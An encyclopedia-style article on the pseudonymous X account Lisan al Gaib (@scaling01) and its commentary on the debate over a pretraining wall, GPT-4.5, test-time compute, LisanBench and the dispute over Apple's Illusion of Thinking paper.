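# Lisan al Gaib (@scaling01) on scaling laws, the pretraining wall and test-time compute

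## The account and the dispute over pretraining in late 2024

Lisan al Gaib (@scaling01) is a pseudonymous X account about AI models. It opened in August 2024 under a name from Frank Herbert's *Dune* and became known for quick commentary on new model releases. Its author also runs their own benchmark, LisanBench, and joined Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and the computing power behind it, on 29 October 2026.

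The handle refers to scaling, the practice of improving AI models by making them larger and training them on more data with more compute. Most of that compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which companies train further before they sell it. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI raised training compute roughly a hundredfold with each generation, and each was clearly better than the last. In November 2024, three months after the account opened, several news organisations reported that the next increase in scale had disappointed the developers who tried it. People then argued over whether there was a "pretraining wall", meaning that more pretraining compute no longer produces worthwhile gains.

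### What the scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many training runs and then use to forecast a larger one. Its simplest form is

L(C) = E + A/C^α

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen. C is the training compute, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because the next word of a text isn't always predictable. A sets the size of the removable part, and the exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks as C grows.

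The fit in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper implies that α is small, about 0.15. If the removable loss starts at 1.00, ten times the compute leaves 0.71, a hundred times leaves 0.50 and a thousand times leaves 0.35. Each tenfold step removes 29% of what remains, so each cut is smaller than the last. To get a second cut of 0.29, a lab would have to multiply its compute by about 35 instead of ten. The curve flattens even when the law holds perfectly, so flattening is no evidence that the law has broken.

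There is also no guarantee that the pattern will continue. The 2020 paper that made these laws famous covered models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 23 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla paper went up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The researchers had no theory to predict whether the pattern would hold beyond these ranges, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, the DeepLearning.AI article that gives the figures.

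Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was one of the first people to document the scaling laws. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he suggests that they work because the patterns in language run smoothly from very common to very rare, and a larger network picks up more of the rare ones. He calls this speculation. He also compares scaling to a chemical reaction with three ingredients: network size, training time and data. If only one increases, the reaction stops when the others run out.

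Customers pay for performance on tasks, not for lower loss. As loss falls, accuracy on a particular task tends to follow an S-curve, changing little at first, then climbing steeply, then levelling off near the top. The same fall in loss can therefore raise scores sharply on one benchmark and leave them unchanged on another.

"Scaling has hit a wall" can mean several things, and the philosopher Toby Ord has since distinguished three of them. The scaling law might fail, so that loss stops falling as the curve predicts. Labs might stop raising their pretraining compute, or raise it more slowly. Or each tenfold increase in compute might bring less practical benefit, whatever happens to the loss. Ord thinks the law may well hold. But he estimates that pretraining compute for frontier models now grows less than threefold a year, down from more than tenfold, and he thinks each tenfold increase now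 brings less benefit, perhaps because the labs had already used all the books and had little better than Reddit comments left to add.

### The reports about Orion

The first report came from The Information, where Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati wrote that improvement in the models underneath ChatGPT appeared to be slowing, and that OpenAI was working on new techniques to make up for it. The article concerned Orion, which OpenAI released the following February as GPT-4.5. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was better at language, but did not reliably beat its predecessor at programming and could cost more to run. OpenAI's researchers partly blamed a shortage of good text. They had trained Orion partly on text from GPT-4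 and o1, and one employee worried that this would make the new model resemble the old ones.

According to these reports, Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, and the remaining three quarters added less than OpenAI hoped. This is less bad than it sounds, because much of any training run goes into its last, slow stretch. Going from a quarter of a run to the whole of it only quadruples the compute, which removes about 19% of the removable loss with α at 0.15. The comparison is rough, since an unfinished large run is not the same as a finished small one.

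A Bloomberg report, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, widened the story to three companies. Two people told Bloomberg that Orion had missed OpenAI's targets and fell short on coding questions outside its training data. They said it was a smaller advance than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was itself smaller than the step used for comparison in The Information's account. Three people said that the next Gemini was below Google's internal expectations. At Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Opus scored higher than the older Opus, but by less than expected given its size and the cost of building and running it.

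Reuters had the most prominent source, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had done as much as anyone to promote scaling. He told Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. That is their paraphrase, and the words they quote directly are milder: "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." A plateau would have suited Sutskever, who by then ran Safe Superintelligence, a startup with far less money than its rivals that he said was working on an alternative to scaling up pretraining. Hu and Tong also report practical problems with large training runs, which suffer hardware failures and can run short of power. Researchers may not know how good the model is until the run ends months later.

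The reports are decent evidence for the third kind of wall and weak evidence for the first. None gives a loss figure for Orion or any other model, so nobody outside could check whether the curve had bent. The anonymous staff described results that were disappointing for the price. Orion's shortage of code to train on also fits Amodei's chemical reaction analogy quite well. A lab that adds compute faster than good data should expect worse results than the curve predicts, because researchers fitted the curve to runs that had enough of both.

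The chief executives disagreed with the pessimism, although they were answering a slightly different question. On 14 November Sam Altman of OpenAI posted "there is no wall". O'Toole (2024), in *AI Quotation of the Year*, takes the post to mean that AI systems in general will keep advancing, partly because of new chips and better algorithms. On that reading, Altman could be right even if Orion was a let-down. Amodei was more careful. On the Fridman podcast, released two days before the Bloomberg report, he called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain. He named data as a limit the field might run into, but expected synthetic data or reasoning models to get around it. Later that month, at a summit covered in Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*, he said he had seen nothing out of character with earlier years. Another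 speaker that day thought that training on internet text with big clusters had "genuinely hit a wall" but that AI progress had not.

Both men needed investors to believe in continued progress, so their confidence deserves about as much weight as Sutskever's doubt. Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, made a fairer point in the labs' defense, that outsiders did not appreciate how high internal expectations were. A model can fall short of those expectations and still be a large improvement.

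As for the second kind of wall, no lab announced that it would stop. Amodei told Fridman that frontier models cost around $1 billion, give or take a factor of three, and that he expected a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. Hardware limited the size of training runs as much as labs' beliefs about scaling did. The biggest training clusters at the end of 2024 held about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the next generation of clusters was not due until late 2025 or early 2026, so no lab could have tried a run ten times larger than Orion that winter.

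### The answer from reasoning models

By then, OpenAI had found another use for compute. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, a reasoning model. Labs make reasoning models by training a base model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Over many rounds, the model learns to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and to go back when a step fails.

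OpenAI's announcement showed two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one, accuracy rose with the compute OpenAI used for RL. In the other, it rose with test-time compute, the compute a model uses while it answers. Both graphs had logarithmic horizontal axes, and in each the points lay close to a straight line.

On such an axis a straight line means

accuracy = a + b × log C

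so that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. This is again a law of diminishing returns. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* summarises Ord's argument that inference is "not a big deal" for just this reason, and raises a doubt about it: if a single $100,000 query could solve a research problem that a $100 query never would, a logarithmic price might be well worth paying. OpenAI also left the actual quantities of compute off both axes, which meant that nobody outside the company could work out what the next step would cost.

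o1 was exciting because the first steps improved results so much. GPT-4o, the model o1 grew out of, solved 12% of the AIME problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a learned scorer chose among 1,000 attempts. The new training produced the large jump, and the later gains took 64 and then 1,000 times as much computing per question. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, spoke that October of "a lot of low-hanging fruit".

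Hu and Tong report that Noam Brown, who worked on o1, told a TED audience that letting a poker bot think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. That ratio should not be applied to language models, because poker is a closed game with exact payoffs, which a program can search in a way that it cannot search an essay or a business plan. A company pays for pretraining once and spreads the cost over every user, but it pays for test-time compute again with each question.

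On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which took the same method further. It scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Transformer had noted a month earlier that existing models scored under 2% on it. o3 also solved about 72% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, it scored 75.7% in a lower-compute setting and 87.5% with 172 times the compute, a gain of roughly five points for each tenfold increase. Newer models have long since passed these scores, but the results changed the argument at the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a passage that Willison (2024) posted on 23 December that the wall was real only in a very narrow sense. He granted that larger models had gained less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but said o3 showed that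 scaling was continuing, with the compute now divided between training and use.

Clark's narrow sense is the pretraining wall, though, and o3 was little evidence against it. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 shows what RL and longer thinking add to a given base model, but not what a bigger base model would add to either. OpenAI evidently expected some gain, since Hu and Tong report that it planned to apply the technique to more and bigger base models.

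### The account's posts in December

No dated post from November 2024 gives the account's view of Orion or of the wall. Its first known post on a related matter, on 13 December, discussed the scaling curves of the Byte Latent Transformer, a Meta design that reads raw bytes instead of tokens and groups them by how predictable they are. Such curves can matter a good deal for the law, because a design that lowers A gives a fixed saving in compute at every scale, while one that raises α gives an advantage that grows with compute. On 16 December the account reviewed OpenAI's recent releases, praising o1 but harshly criticizing how OpenAI had launched it.

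Two further pieces of evidence are second-hand, from AI News, a newsletter that uses a language model to summarise posts on X. AI News' *o3 is all you need* (2024) reports that between 20 and 23 December the account described the o1 models as "narrow scientific superintelligence" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and complained that people misuse and overrate the term AGI. AI News' *PRIME* (2025), covering 3 to 6 January, reports that it stressed compute scaling as a route to superintelligence, along with the role of test-time compute. If the summaries are accurate, the account believed in scaling by the new year and counted test-time compute as part of it. However, both are one-line summaries that do not mention pretraining, so they cannot show what it thought about the return on a larger base model.

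On 26 December the account posted notes on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released. Many people drew conclusions about scaling from V3 because it was so cheap. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for any one token (37 billion of 671 billion). DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, about thirty times as many as any of the Chinchilla experiments had used.

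A standard rule puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. For V3 that gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs

Outside estimates of the original GPT-4's training compute are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so DeepSeek used perhaps a sixth as much to train a clearly better model 21 months later.

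DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The hours are believable, since they imply that each chip ran at about a third of its theoretical speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. But the figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's technical report excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architecture and data. The figure also omits salaries and the cost of developing the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's later training. It is therefore not comparable to another lab's whole budget, though plenty of commentators compared the two.

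Even a full account of V3's cost would not have settled whether scaling is worth the money. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) interprets the C in the formula as "logical compute", an abstract amount of work by the model, separate from the practical burden of supplying that work. DeepSeek reduced that burden, partly through low-precision arithmetic, and also got more out of each operation. If its methods made every FLOP worth k ordinary ones, the removable loss would become A/(kC)^α, which is lower at every scale, but the next tenfold increase in compute would still remove the same 29% of it. V3 alone cannot show whether that increase is worth buying, because that requires comparing models of very different sizes built to the same recipe.

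Cheaper training could strengthen or weaken the incentive to scale. It lets a rich lab buy a larger run for the same money, but it also lets a rival match last year's expensive model for less, which makes being first less profitable. The Decoder had taken the narrowing gap between open models and those of the leading companies as a sign that the whole industry had reached a plateau, citing converging scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That inference is shaky because scores bunch together near the top of any exam, and followers with better methods will close a gap whether or not the leaders are still improving.

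## GPT-4.5 and the return on ten times the compute

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, and the account posted a seven-part thread about it the same day. The thread quoted the claim that GPT-4.5 "scales pre-training further" from the system card, the document on testing and safety that OpenAI publishes with a new model. It also showed the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. Both the claim and the score came from OpenAI, so they don't show whether the account thought the larger training run was worthwhile. The account later measured the model itself with LisanBench.

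OpenAI (2025) reported in the card that GPT-4.5 solved 38% of SWE-bench tasks at the first attempt, 2 to 7 points better than GPT-4o and 30 points worse than Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long research tasks. OpenAI ran 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so chance alone could shift a score by about four points either way, and the low end of the gain over GPT-4o could be noise.

### OpenAI's two axes

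OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes pretraining and reasoning as "complementary paradigms" and two axes of intelligence. OpenAI says more pretraining gives a model broader knowledge and better intuition, while reasoning lets it work through hard problems in mathematics and science. GPT-4.5 was a step along the pretraining axis only, since it answers without a long chain of intermediate steps. OpenAI expected such models to become a stronger foundation for later reasoning models.

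The announcement compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on its high setting:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (general exam in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 74.4% | 69.1% | – |
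| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every line. Its mathematics score quadrupled and was still less than half of o3-mini's.

The extra pretraining shows most clearly in factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short and obscure factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly, GPT-4o 38%, o1 47% and o3-mini 15%. OpenAI had made o1 by training GPT-4o to reason, so reasoning seems to have added about 9 points, while a bigger pretraining run added 24. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, reasoning helped much more, raising accuracy from 28% to 55%, but GPT-4.5 reached 78%. In mathematics o1 did better, scoring 74% on AIME to GPT-4.5's 37%. These results are decent support for OpenAI's claim that the two kinds of scaling do different things, since a model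 can work out a proof by reasoning but not an obscure date that it never stored.

On 15 June 2026, in a discussion of what size gives a model that later training cannot, the account ranked models by its guesses at their total parameters and put GPT-4.5 first. OpenAI has never published a parameter count for GPT-4.5, so nobody outside the company can check the ranking. Outsiders usually infer a model's size from its price and speed, and both suggested that GPT-4.5 was enormous. At its release, one OpenAI researcher called it "(probably) the largest model in the world".

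Other guesses show how loose this kind of estimate is. In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, guessed that the model has 5 to 7 trillion total parameters, with about 600 billion active for each token. He reached ten times GPT-4's compute by assuming five times the parameters and twice the data. But training compute depends on active parameters, and 600 billion is only three times the 200 billion he gives for GPT-4. With twice the data, that makes six times the compute. Lambert asked readers to put big error bars on these figures. Because total and active parameters differ, a ranking by total size, like the account's, is also not a ranking by training compute.

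### The price

*Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) listed GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, and o1 cost $15 and $60. GPT-4.5 was therefore 30 times as expensive as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as expensive for output, and it scored seven points higher on SWE-bench.

The comparison with reasoning models is closer than it looks, because they write many more tokens. GPT-4.5 cost 2.5 times as much as o1 per output token, so o1 was more expensive when its reasoning made an answer more than 2.5 times as long. This difference in length doesn't offset GPT-4.5's disadvantage against o3-mini on mathematics or software repairs, where the smaller model scored far higher at about a fiftieth of the price.

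Lambert expected prices to fall from GPT-4.5's high launch level, as they had after GPT-4. GPT-4 launched in March 2023 at $30 and $60 per million input and output tokens, twelve and six times what GPT-4o cost when GPT-4.5 appeared. But OpenAI said GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o, and warned at launch that it might not keep selling developers access to the model. About six weeks later, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

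OpenAI described GPT-4.5 inconsistently. It ended the announcement by claiming that every new order of magnitude of compute brings novel capabilities. In the system card, it called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" and reported no new frontier capabilities compared with earlier reasoning models. OpenAI deleted the "frontier" line within hours, for reasons that Fortune (2025) called unclear.

### What a tenfold step should buy

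The 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that made scaling laws famous found that loss falls with training compute roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 100^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79, a cut of about 21%. These cuts apply to the whole loss because this version of the law has no floor E. With a floor, the cut is smaller. If the part above the floor were a tenth of the loss, ten times the compute would take 29% off that part under the Chinchilla fit, but only about 3% off the total. These percentages don't convert into benchmark points.

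The factor of ten comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access to the model. In the notes that Willison quotes, he wrote that it "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4". OpenAI has not published the number, but rough estimates are consistent with his figure. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* (Chow and Gross-Whitaker, 2025) puts GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs, so ten times that would be 2.5 × 10^26. A commenter on *How to update if pre-training is dead* calculated that a single system of 100,000 H100 chips, running for three months at 40% of its theoretical speed, would supply about 3 × 10^26. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, later said that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to train across several.

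A tenfold increase in compute is a smaller step than people had come to expect from the version numbers. In OpenAI's talk about the training run, which Lockwood partly transcribed and annotated, a speaker explained that each whole version number conventionally meant a hundredfold increase. Two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one, so a tenfold increase is half a version and 4.5 was the right name. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a whole version, so comparing GPT-4.5 with it is not like for like.

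That defense is weaker if GPT-4.5 was also an attempt at GPT-5. Epoch AI, which Lisan al Gaib later joined, suggests in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that it probably was. If so, OpenAI had hoped to get a full version's improvement from half the usual increase in compute, which makes the gloom in the Orion reports easier to understand.

Karpathy felt that GPT-4.5 was a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. He remembered the same difficulty two years earlier, at a hackathon where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. On this point his notes describe a similar experience with both releases, though people often cite them as evidence of a slowdown. He also ran public polls asking readers to compare writing by GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won four rounds out of five. OpenAI's own testers had preferred GPT-4.5 in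 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question. Both results are weak evidence, because Karpathy's polls had only five questions and OpenAI chose its own testers.

### Failure or on trend

In *Hot take*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long predicted that scaling would disappoint, called GPT-4.5 "mostly a nothing burger" and took it as proof that pure scaling had failed. He noted that it still hallucinated and made stupid errors, that it was barely better than the latest Claude on some measures, and that xAI's Grok 3, another very large model, had been just as underwhelming. But on the same day, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that GPT-4.5 was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm".

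Marcus's evidence doesn't support his strongest claim, that pure scaling would hit a wall. No scaling law predicts that a single tenfold increase in compute will eliminate hallucinations, and on SimpleQA they fell from 62% to 37%. His weaker claim is that scaling would "at least reach a point of massively diminishing returns". That fairly describes a model that cost so much more to run than GPT-4o for gains that many users struggled to notice.

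To measure the trend, Trevor Chow and his co-author took eight text-only Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. They assumed that Meta's methods had barely changed in that time, fitted benchmark scores to pretraining compute, and extended the line to GPT-4.5's estimated compute. GPT-4.5's scores were on or above the line.

This is better evidence than anyone's impressions, but it has two weaknesses. The largest Llama 3 model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, so the line is extrapolated to about six times the compute of its last data point. The evidence also compares models from different companies. If OpenAI's data or later training was better than Meta's, GPT-4.5 could land on Meta's line even if the extra compute helped less than it should have.

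Chow and Gross-Whitaker's explanation for the disappointment is more convincing. When GPT-4 came out, the public alternative was GPT-3.5, but GPT-4.5 followed two years of improved versions of GPT-4. The two estimate that models like GPT-4o were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 while performing as well or better. Developers had achieved this with better data late in training and more feedback from people and other models. They then used RL to produce o1 and o3. Users compared GPT-4.5 with all these models, which hid any effect of the tenfold increase in compute alone.

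Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer until the previous autumn, thought the real issue was where to put additional compute. Axios quotes his view that o1's lead on most problems showed that "pre-training isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025". He added that pretraining wasn't dead and that reasoning still offered easier gains. Epoch AI later estimated that reasoning training let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of reasoning training matches $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the older kind of training. Epoch AI warns that the estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark, and the SimpleQA scores suggest that it would greatly overstate the saving for factual recall.

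McGrew's argument explains OpenAI's behavior without a pretraining wall. If two investments are both worthwhile and one returns ten times as much, a company short of chips will choose the better one for a while. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

### The comparison nobody could make

Measuring the effect of the tenfold increase in compute would require testing the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 in the same way before any further training, or giving both the same further training and then comparing them. OpenAI published neither comparison. A reader commenting on Chow and Gross-Whitaker's article made much the same point, adding that developers had become better at aiming later training at the benchmarks people watch.

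Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o probably understates the benefit of the larger pretraining run, because OpenAI had improved GPT-4o over many releases. Lambert adds that a much smaller model is quicker to experiment on, and suspects that OpenAI had used Orion to help train the latest GPT-4o, in which case GPT-4o already had some of that benefit. A comparison with the original GPT-4 probably overstates the benefit, since GPT-4.5 also had two years of improvements in architecture, data and post-training.

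On a multi-language coding test run by Paul Gauthier, who develops the programming tool Aider, GPT-4.5 scored 45%, GPT-4o 23% and DeepSeek-V3 48%. DeepSeek-V3's training run used perhaps one seventy-fifth of GPT-4.5's compute. If differences in training recipe can outweigh a gap that large, comparing two finished products can't isolate the effect of ten times the compute.

The loss curve would at least show whether the scaling law had held, but OpenAI kept that private too. In the talk, its staff described test loss as predictable and said they measured it on the company's internal code, which the model could not have seen in training. They also said that earlier models had mainly been short of compute, but that from GPT-4.5 onwards they were short of data for some purposes. Lambert's guess of five times the parameters and twice the data would fit a data shortage. The Chinchilla paper recommends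 growing both equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. If GPT-4.5 had too little data, a weak result might reflect the supply of text more than the effect of scale.

A reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 would have tested OpenAI's claim that bigger base models make better foundations. OpenAI focused instead on a smaller model for GPT-5. Epoch AI's explanation is that the new training methods needed many experiments, which were slow and expensive on a model of GPT-4.5's size, and that competitors, especially Anthropic in coding, left OpenAI little time.

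## Testing reasoning models and test-time compute in 2025

Outsiders had no reasoning version of GPT-4.5 to examine, so they had to compare the models that companies sold. On 30 May 2025 the account released LisanBench, a word game for comparing them cheaply.

### LisanBench

A model gets a starting word and tries to write the longest chain of English words it can by adding, removing or replacing one letter at a time, such as hat, chat, chant, chart. It may not use a word twice. A program checks every step against a dictionary, and a model's score is the total length of its valid chains. The first version had ten starting words, and running 57 models on it cost about $50.

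Some starting words are much easier than others. LisanBench's website gives "hat" as an easy example, with many possible next words, and "countries" as a hard one. A model can't reuse a word within a chain, so a poor early choice can leave it with no valid next word later.

OpenAI's o3 came first, using 30,000 to 40,000 reasoning tokens per starting word. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 beat it on three of the ten words with about a third as many tokens. Compute per token rises with the number of active parameters, so if Opus 4 had three times as many as o3, the two used about the same amount of compute. Neither company publishes its models' active parameter counts. GPT-4.5 was among the best non-reasoning models, which suggests that its large pretraining run helped here too.

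OpenAI's o1 beat o3-mini and o4-mini, which is the result that bears most directly on pretraining. The two mini models are newer, but OpenAI built them to be small, and the account concluded that size still matters. This is reasonable for word games, because rare words keep a chain going and a bigger model probably knows more of them, just as GPT-4.5 knew more obscure facts. In competition mathematics, however, o3-mini on its high setting beats o1. The models also differ in training data, RL and thinking time, and the account did not control for any of these.

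The first version came with the caveats that ten starting words were few and that results depend on how a model splits words into tokens. A model that reads "chant" as a single token has to recall the spelling before it can change a letter. The later version has 50 starting words, three attempts at each, and a second score that gives more credit for rare words and for steps where few legal moves existed. These changes reduce the role of luck, but they can't separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked fifth overall but first for valid moves in a post, apparently about LisanBench, that Backlist's *@scaling01* (2026) lists under 30 May 2026. This means that writing long chains and avoiding invalid moves are partly different skills.

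The site also lists persistence among the abilities the game tests, and models that stop early score poorly. This is awkward for Lisan al Gaib, who, nine days after releasing LisanBench, defended reasoning models that had stopped early on someone else's test.

### Apple's puzzles

The other test came from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, it swaps two rows of checkers. In River Crossing, it ferries actors and their agents over a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, it rearranges stacks of blocks.

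Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens for each attempt and checked every move in a simulator. They also measured o3-mini's accuracy.

With equal test-time compute, the non-reasoning models did as well as or better than the reasoning models on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard ones. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt barely changed the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed.

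The most important finding for test-time compute was that the reasoning models used more tokens as the puzzles got harder, but began to use fewer near the point of collapse, with most of their token budget unused. Shojaee and colleagues call this "a fundamental scaling limitation". Marcus agreed, writing in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that it was bad news for anyone hoping that inference-time compute would rescue language models after pure scaling had disappointed.

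### The reply of 8 June

The account reran the Tower of Hanoi with Apple's prompts and posted its objections on 8 June. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, and Apple's answer format uses about ten tokens per move, so

tokens ≈ 10 × (2^N − 1)

Each extra disk doubles the length of the solution. Thirteen disks take about 82,000 tokens and fourteen take about 164,000, more than the 128,000 that the account gave as Sonnet's output limit. The limit also has to cover any reasoning before the answer. Every model therefore had to score zero past 13 disks, however well it could reason.

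The account's other point was that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it gets the whole N-disk solution right with probability p^(2^N − 1). At 99.99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 13 disks only about 44% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Success at 99.99% per move | Success at 99.3% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 99% | 41% |
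| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 97% | 17% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 95% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 44% | about 0 |
| 14 | 16,383 | 163,830 | 19% | about 0 |

The point about length is correct, and Apple's actual cap of 64,000 tokens makes it stronger, since even the solution for 13 disks would not fit. In a later revision, Shojaee and colleagues dropped all towers with more than 12 disks. But they replied that the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer needs fewer than 3,000 tokens. Neither the token limit nor an error rate of one move in 10,000 can explain failures at that size.

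A higher error rate could explain much of it. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight-disk puzzles 18% of the time, which implies about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, success would drop from 41% at seven disks to 3% at nine, which looks like a sudden collapse even though the model's reasoning has not changed.

But some of Apple's other results don't fit a constant error rate. At a constant rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move for a tall tower as for a short one, provided both solutions were long enough. Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made a mistake before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. If random mistakes were the main problem, this should have helped. Instead, R1 collapsed at eight disks, one fewer than before.

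### Unable or unwilling

The account's own observations suggest a better explanation, which is that models stop working through the moves when a puzzle needs too many of them. Above about seven disks, Sonnet described the puzzle and the algorithm, then wrote out an answer without reasoning through individual steps. Token use peaked at around 9 to 11 disks, which the account took to be the point where models refuse to write everything down. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, saw something similar when he gave R1 ten disks. It worked out that the solution had 1,023 moves, concluded that producing them all by hand was impossible and looked for a shortcut.

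Another critique, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Claude Opus, cited the account's replication as evidence that models know the pattern and choose to cut the answer short. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. Nearly all the answers were right, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. He also conceded that the collapse came well before any token limit.

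The program test is less impressive than it looks. Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model can reproduce one without being able to follow it. Marcus likewise complains in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that language models can't be trusted to run an algorithm as problems get longer and less familiar.

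Zvi Mowshowitz's *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, a blog post that reproduces the account's thread, quotes Colin Fraser, who argued that a model able to carry out a sequence of logical steps would solve the puzzle, and these models didn't. Mowshowitz answered that not doing something on one test doesn't show that a model can't do it. That is true, but people paying for test-time compute gain nothing from a bigger token budget if the model doesn't use it, whether or not it could.

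*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) came close to separating the two explanations by splitting the Tower of Hanoi into short requests for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each request gave the model the current position and asked for only the next few moves, so it never had to write a long answer. The researchers made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and Gemini still began to fail at around eight. Two copies of Gemini working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving back and forth without progress. The unwillingness that the account described was probably real, but it doesn't explain all of the failures.

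The account's thread covered only the Tower of Hanoi, and its arithmetic doesn't apply to Apple's puzzles with shorter solutions. Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color takes 24 moves, and the models were already failing at that size. At ten tokens per move, that answer is about 240 tokens long.

Lawsen spotted a worse flaw in River Crossing. Apple's larger puzzles used a boat that held three people, which makes them unsolvable with six or more pairs. The original paper had marked models down for failing these cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases but kept their conclusion, because most of their models had failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

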